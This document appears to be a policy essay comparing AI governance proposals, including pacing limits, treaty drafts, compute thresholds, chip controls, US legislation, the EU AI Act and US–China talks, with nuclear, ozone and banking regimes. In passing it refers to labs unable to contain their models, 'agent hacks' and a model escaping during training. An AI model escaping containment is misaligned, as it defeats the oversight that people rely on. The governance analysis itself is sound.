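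Companies can deliver less than they voluntarily promise. Altman said that OpenAI would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but its pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The response since July looks more like the one that followed Herstatt's collapse than the one that led to the Montreal Protocol, since it produced a non-binding understanding and left the hard rules for later. But it is too early to say the warnings have failed. The Montreal Protocol took 28 months after the report of the ozone hole, and fewer than five months have passed since the Hugging Face break-in. A bigger concern is that people can interpret the incidents in opposite ways, since OpenAI's pauses may show that developers can police themselves or that they can't contain their own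 models. Stricter rules also seem to require a greater sacrifice than replacing CFCs did, as the argument about China shows.

### Ways to gain time

One option is an interim limit while talks continue. Anthropic adopted a small one on 30 November. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future AI more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this as a step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026), and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

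Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. With Amodei's proposed legal minimum, the total would be 12 to 18 months, roughly half the time between the ozone hole report and the Montreal Protocol. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. However, a wait has value beyond the time it adds, because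 it gives testers a chance to find faults in a model before that model helps to build its successor.

In November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years without inspectors. They had still not agreed on a treaty when the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests that it must have prepared in advance. A pause in AI training would need a way to detect such preparations.

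Governments can also agree on rules that tighten automatically. The original Montreal Protocol scheduled a freeze on CFCs in 1989, a 20% cut in 1993 and a 50% cut in 1998, so a government that wanted more time had to persuade the others to change the treaty. Basel III had a schedule too, but each government could postpone its own rules, and several have. Limits on AGI should therefore tighten on dates that no single government can easily change.

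OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, would instead let limits loosen. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These could rise as safety measures improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this a fancy way of having no limits. That seems too harsh, since a binding threshold would put the burden of proof on the developer. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass it, and the proposal can't slow anyone down until both are specified.

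Starting with a few countries is another way to save time. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the partial test ban in under two weeks, after years of larger and slower talks, and most other countries joined later. Similarly, the United States and Britain announced a joint bank capital standard in January 1987. Other governments did not want their banks shut out of New York and London, and agreed on Basel I 18 months later. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers. Because the two are rivals, the closer precedent is the test ban, which left out underground explosions.

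Preparing institutions early would probably save the most time. Governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before the ozone hole report, so they already had a forum when it was published, just as bank regulators already had the Basel Committee in 2008. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Some of the design work could start inside companies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Regulators could help write the standard for these documents now and make it compulsory later.

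Hardware controls need the earliest start. Ansari cites estimates that full on-chip controls would take five and a half to eight years to come into wide enough use, even if governments agreed tomorrow. An agreement that had to work before then would depend on cruder checks already available, such as visits to data centres, cloud providers' usage records and examiners inside the companies.

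## What have treaty drafts, laws and diplomacy borrowed from the three regimes so far?

People drafting AI treaties have borrowed mostly from nuclear and chemical arms control, while recent proposals for American law borrow more from banking and nuclear safety regulation. Hardly anyone cites the Montreal Protocol, although several proposals include very similar mechanisms. Governments have adopted much less than the drafters want. The European Union has a law with real powers, and the United States and China have agreed to talk.

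### A ban with inspectors

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It is a version of the MIRI draft whose voting rules were discussed earlier. Notes on each article list the treaties the drafters had in mind, so their borrowing is easy to check.

| Size of training run, in operations | Rule |
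|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The government reports the run beforehand and supplies the training code; the agency has 30 days to respond and can extend this |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the agency's council makes an exception |

The draft also caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations. Many of these models' weights are already public, so governments can't stop people from running them, but they might prevent large modifications.

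Within 120 days, each government would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared sites that inspectors monitor. Sixteen of these chips, the most that could stay undeclared in one cluster, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters estimate that 16 chips could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations in a week but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. They admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

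The proposed declarations, inspections and register of chips all follow the IAEA's example. The drafters also suggest an arrangement for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty. It would be similar to the agreement with the United States and the IAEA under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

The draft differs from the NPT in three important ways. First, it gives no group of states special rights, since nobody may build superintelligence. Second, it copies the NPT's exit clause almost word for word but requires 12 months' notice instead of three. A departing state must also first give up its chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. These conditions are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal. Third, members could sabotage or bomb a project that threatened to produce superintelligence, and other members would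 promise not to retaliate.

The drafters cite the 2025 attacks on Iran as a precedent for such strikes, but inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after those attacks. The drafters also note that Iran had agreed to keep its centrifuges at two sites, both of which were later hit. A government asked to gather its chips in a few declared buildings might conclude that it would be showing attackers where to strike.

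Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. This idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members requested no such "challenge inspections" in its first 25 years. An unused power may still deter cheating, but it is poor evidence that governments would accept 20 inspections a year.

The draft would forbid work on more efficient training methods, because a compute limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. This ban has no counterpart in the NPT. It is modeled on a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring imaginable. They concede that a handful of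 people with ordinary computers could still develop a new approach unnoticed.

The draft's trade rules are closest to those of the Montreal Protocol. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and the drafters describe access to chips as an incentive to join. They cite the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Cold War export controls as precedents, but mention the Montreal Protocol only as a treaty that Congress put into American law. The draft also leaves out the Protocol's fund. Members could contribute voluntarily to safety research and beneficial uses of AI, but nobody would have to pay poorer countries' costs.

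Aaron Scher of MIRI accepts that the nuclear comparison is imperfect. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he says that the market for AI is much larger, but that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage. Governments that believed this about superintelligence would have much less reason to cheat. The whole draft depends on governments believing it, and few have said that they do.

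### A pause that safety institutes could trigger

A less drastic treaty would let developers continue until officials found a problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals before making its own. The compute thresholds in those proposals ranged from 10^21 operations, in a treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. The 16 chips in the previous example would reach the lowest threshold in about 17 hours and the highest in about 20 years. Nobody can derive a threshold for AI from physics the way the IAEA could for plutonium.

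Scholefield and colleagues would let a network of government AI safety institutes set the threshold. The institutes would test models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and could work only if both the United States and China joined.

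The paper acknowledges that the customer checks come from finance. It also cites the IAEA's reviews of safety culture at nuclear plants, and an American target for new reactors of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. But the overall structure is most like international bank supervision, a comparison the paper doesn't make. National officials would examine the companies in their own country and accept each other's results.

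Bank supervisors can rely on each other partly because most governments want their own banks to be sound. If an AI safety institute ordered a pause, its country might lose its lead, and that country's own government would have to enforce the order. China has no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together do similar work.

The treaty also leaves unclear what should happen when the institutes can't tell whether a model's risk is acceptable, which may be often. They should be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but governments must stop development only if the institutes determine that it is unacceptable. METR was in roughly this position in October, when it guessed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but thought the company's evidence was inadequate. Pausing development whenever the institutes are uncertain might keep most large models paused for years,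 but the treaty might rarely stop anything if uncertainty isn't enough to require a pause.

### Limits built into chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would build some of its enforcement into the hardware. Chips could stop working after a set number of operations, or need a new licence to continue. Uranium can't be disabled this way, so this would be an improvement on the nuclear regime if engineers could make it secure.

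The plan's four main precedents are the nuclear regime, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Wassenaar Arrangement (under which governments coordinate controls on exports with military uses) and Operation Warp Speed (the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production). The Montreal Protocol is not among them, even though the plan includes quotas for chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these quotas to American limits on making controlled drugs and to the oil cartel OPEC.

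They could have drawn a useful argument from the ozone precedent. Quotas made the remaining CFCs more valuable, and from 1990 Congress taxed the chemicals, partly to recover the producers' windfall. Chip quotas could likewise raise prices and win over some chip makers, but not AI developers, who would pay those prices.

The paper also suggests that officials lower compute limits whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less compute. The limits would then change in response to evidence rather than on a fixed timetable, but developers would have a reason to hide their most efficient methods.

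The paper again draws on banking for customer checks. It cites a $1.3 billion fine that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 as a sign of how seriously governments can enforce the rules. The case also shows that a large bank's checks can fail for years before anyone penalises it.

### Proposals for American law

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, would place federal examiners inside the leading companies. It names the oversight of big banks and nuclear power plants as its models. Government agencies would first publish a scale of AI hazards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with required safeguards at each level that examiners could then check.

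They would have full access to facilities and models, but the framework does not specify whether they could halt a training run or a release. It also has no international part, so it would not restrain a developer abroad.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, and report any material change within four business days. Publicly traded American companies already report their finances on a similar timetable. But those reports are public, so investors can respond to bad news by selling their shares. Because the AI reports would be confidential, officials alone would have to put pressure on developers.

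The accord that President Trump and company leaders signed in September has neither source of pressure. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority would receive the companies' reports or impose sanctions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the safeguards sensible but notes that nothing compels companies to adopt them. The Basel Committee's standards are also voluntary, but governments turn them into law, and the accord has no such step.

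Even without any such system, officials have held back models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-5.6, at around the time it restricted Anthropic's strongest models. So the government can act quickly, but a company could not have known in advance what would trigger the intervention or how to satisfy officials.

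The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason, argues that the bill would cover systems already in use.

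The nearest precedent in the three regimes for a US ban on superintelligence is the US ban on CFC aerosols, which came nine years before the Montreal Protocol. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, but a ban on superintelligence would protect Americans only from their own developers, so it would need a treaty sooner.

The bill will lapse unless members pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Reason reports that Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

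### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

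Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some of this looks like bank supervision. The Act uses the financial term "systemic risk", puts extra duties on developers of the largest models, and lets one authority inspect the companies. But it mostly follows European product safety law, which requires manufacturers to meet safety standards and lets officials remove dangerous goods from sale. No examiners work permanently inside AI companies, and developers don't need a licence to start training. The main sanction, as in aviation, is the loss of access to a large market.

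Regulating AI models as products works badly when harm occurs before a sale, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers argued that the exemption covers such testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. They could settle whether the Act covers the most worrying incidents of 2026.

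The reporting rule has a similar weakness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the legal definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems and can exclude incidents that cause no physical damage. The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. Guidelines are easier to challenge in court than the text of a law, so companies that want to report little still have an argument for doing so.

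### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

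The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Such a promise would be broader than the written one from November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

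None of this resembles the NPT, which has members, prohibitions and inspectors. The incident channel is closer to the 1963 hotline, or to a convention that states adopted through the IAEA five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The convention requires governments to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union had announced the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout. If a Chinese or American laboratory lost control of a model, the other country might have no instruments that could detect it, so an AI channel depends more on each government's willingness to admit a failure.

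A channel does not necessarily lead to limits. The partial test ban soon followed the hotline, but only after years of separate negotiations.

Some writers think China and the United States could agree on more without much goodwill. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Arms control between the superpowers supports the idea that rivals can make agreements without trust. But restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is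 constrained too, and neither the dialogue nor the Shenzhen talks has publicly produced a way to verify this.

### Provisions and their origins

This table compares the main provisions with the three regimes. Drafters may have arrived at a provision independently even if it closely resembles one of the regimes.

| Provision | Where it appears | Closest regime | Do the drafters cite it for this? |
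|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at declared data centres | If Anyone Builds It | Nuclear | Yes |
| No chip sales to outsiders | If Anyone Builds It | Ozone | No, they cite arms and export controls |
| Limits that officials can change without a new treaty | If Anyone Builds It; Scholefield and colleagues | Ozone | No |
| Quotas for chip production | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ozone | No, they cite drug quotas and OPEC |
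| Identity checks on cloud customers | Scholefield and colleagues; Al Ramiah and colleagues | Finance | Yes |
| Federal examiners inside companies | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Finance | Yes, along with nuclear power plants |
| Withdrawal of unsafe models from sale | EU AI Act | None; it comes from product safety law | Not applicable |
| Channel for AI incidents | United States and China | Nuclear, but not the NPT | Not applicable |

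Drafters may overlook the Montreal Protocol because they think of AI as a weapon, or because CFCs seem too easy a problem to be relevant. They have been readier to borrow its pressure on outsiders than its help for poorer members. India and China joined the Protocol only after members had agreed to a fund for that help, so countries that feel left behind might be less willing to join a treaty that includes only the pressure.

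### Several overlapping bodies

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment expect these efforts to lead to a "regime complex", in which different groups of states join different bodies with overlapping tasks, rather than to a single agency. As Scholefield and colleagues summarise their reasons, the United States, China and the EU compete with each other and prefer different rules, and treaties take a long time to negotiate. In the short term, Klein and Patrick expect non-binding agreements and shared norms, which might lead to firmer ones. They cite climate change as an example of a regime complex, since treaties, scientific panels, UN agencies and coalitions of companies all address parts of the problem.

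This has held up well as a forecast since its publication in 2024. By late 2026 AI had a UN scientific panel, a European regulator, several national safety institutes and a dialogue between the two leading powers, but no single agency in charge. The arrangement has some advantages. A dispute like the one over Iran can block a whole NPT review conference, whereas the EU can enforce its AI law even while the United States and China disagree.

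The main objection is that dangers can develop in the gaps between institutions. Before 2008, American states regulated AIG's insurance companies, and a federal agency for savings banks oversaw the parent. Neither stopped an AIG unit from making the promises on mortgage securities that led to the company's rescue. HFCs fell into a similar gap because they harmed the climate, and until 2016 the Montreal Protocol controlled only substances that deplete ozone.

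The most obvious gap in AI governance is the period before a model's release. The EU's clearest powers begin when a model reaches the market, the American accord leaves audits to company boards, and the UN panel only publishes assessments. A model that escaped during training could fall outside all three. Huw Roberts and colleagues suggest that an expert body could informally coordinate the institutions. The Financial Stability Board does this for finance, but its members include the ministries and regulators that can act on its findings.

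Even the If Anyone Builds It drafters expect several treaties to divide up the work of their single draft, just as separate agreements created the IAEA, limited the spread of nuclear weapons and cut the superpowers' arsenals. They disagree with Klein and Patrick mainly about whether anyone needs authority over every large training run. Overlapping bodies could handle fraud, unsafe products and many cyberattacks, because if one body fails, others have time to correct the problem. But if one unsupervised project could cause an irreversible disaster, someone would have to oversee every project.
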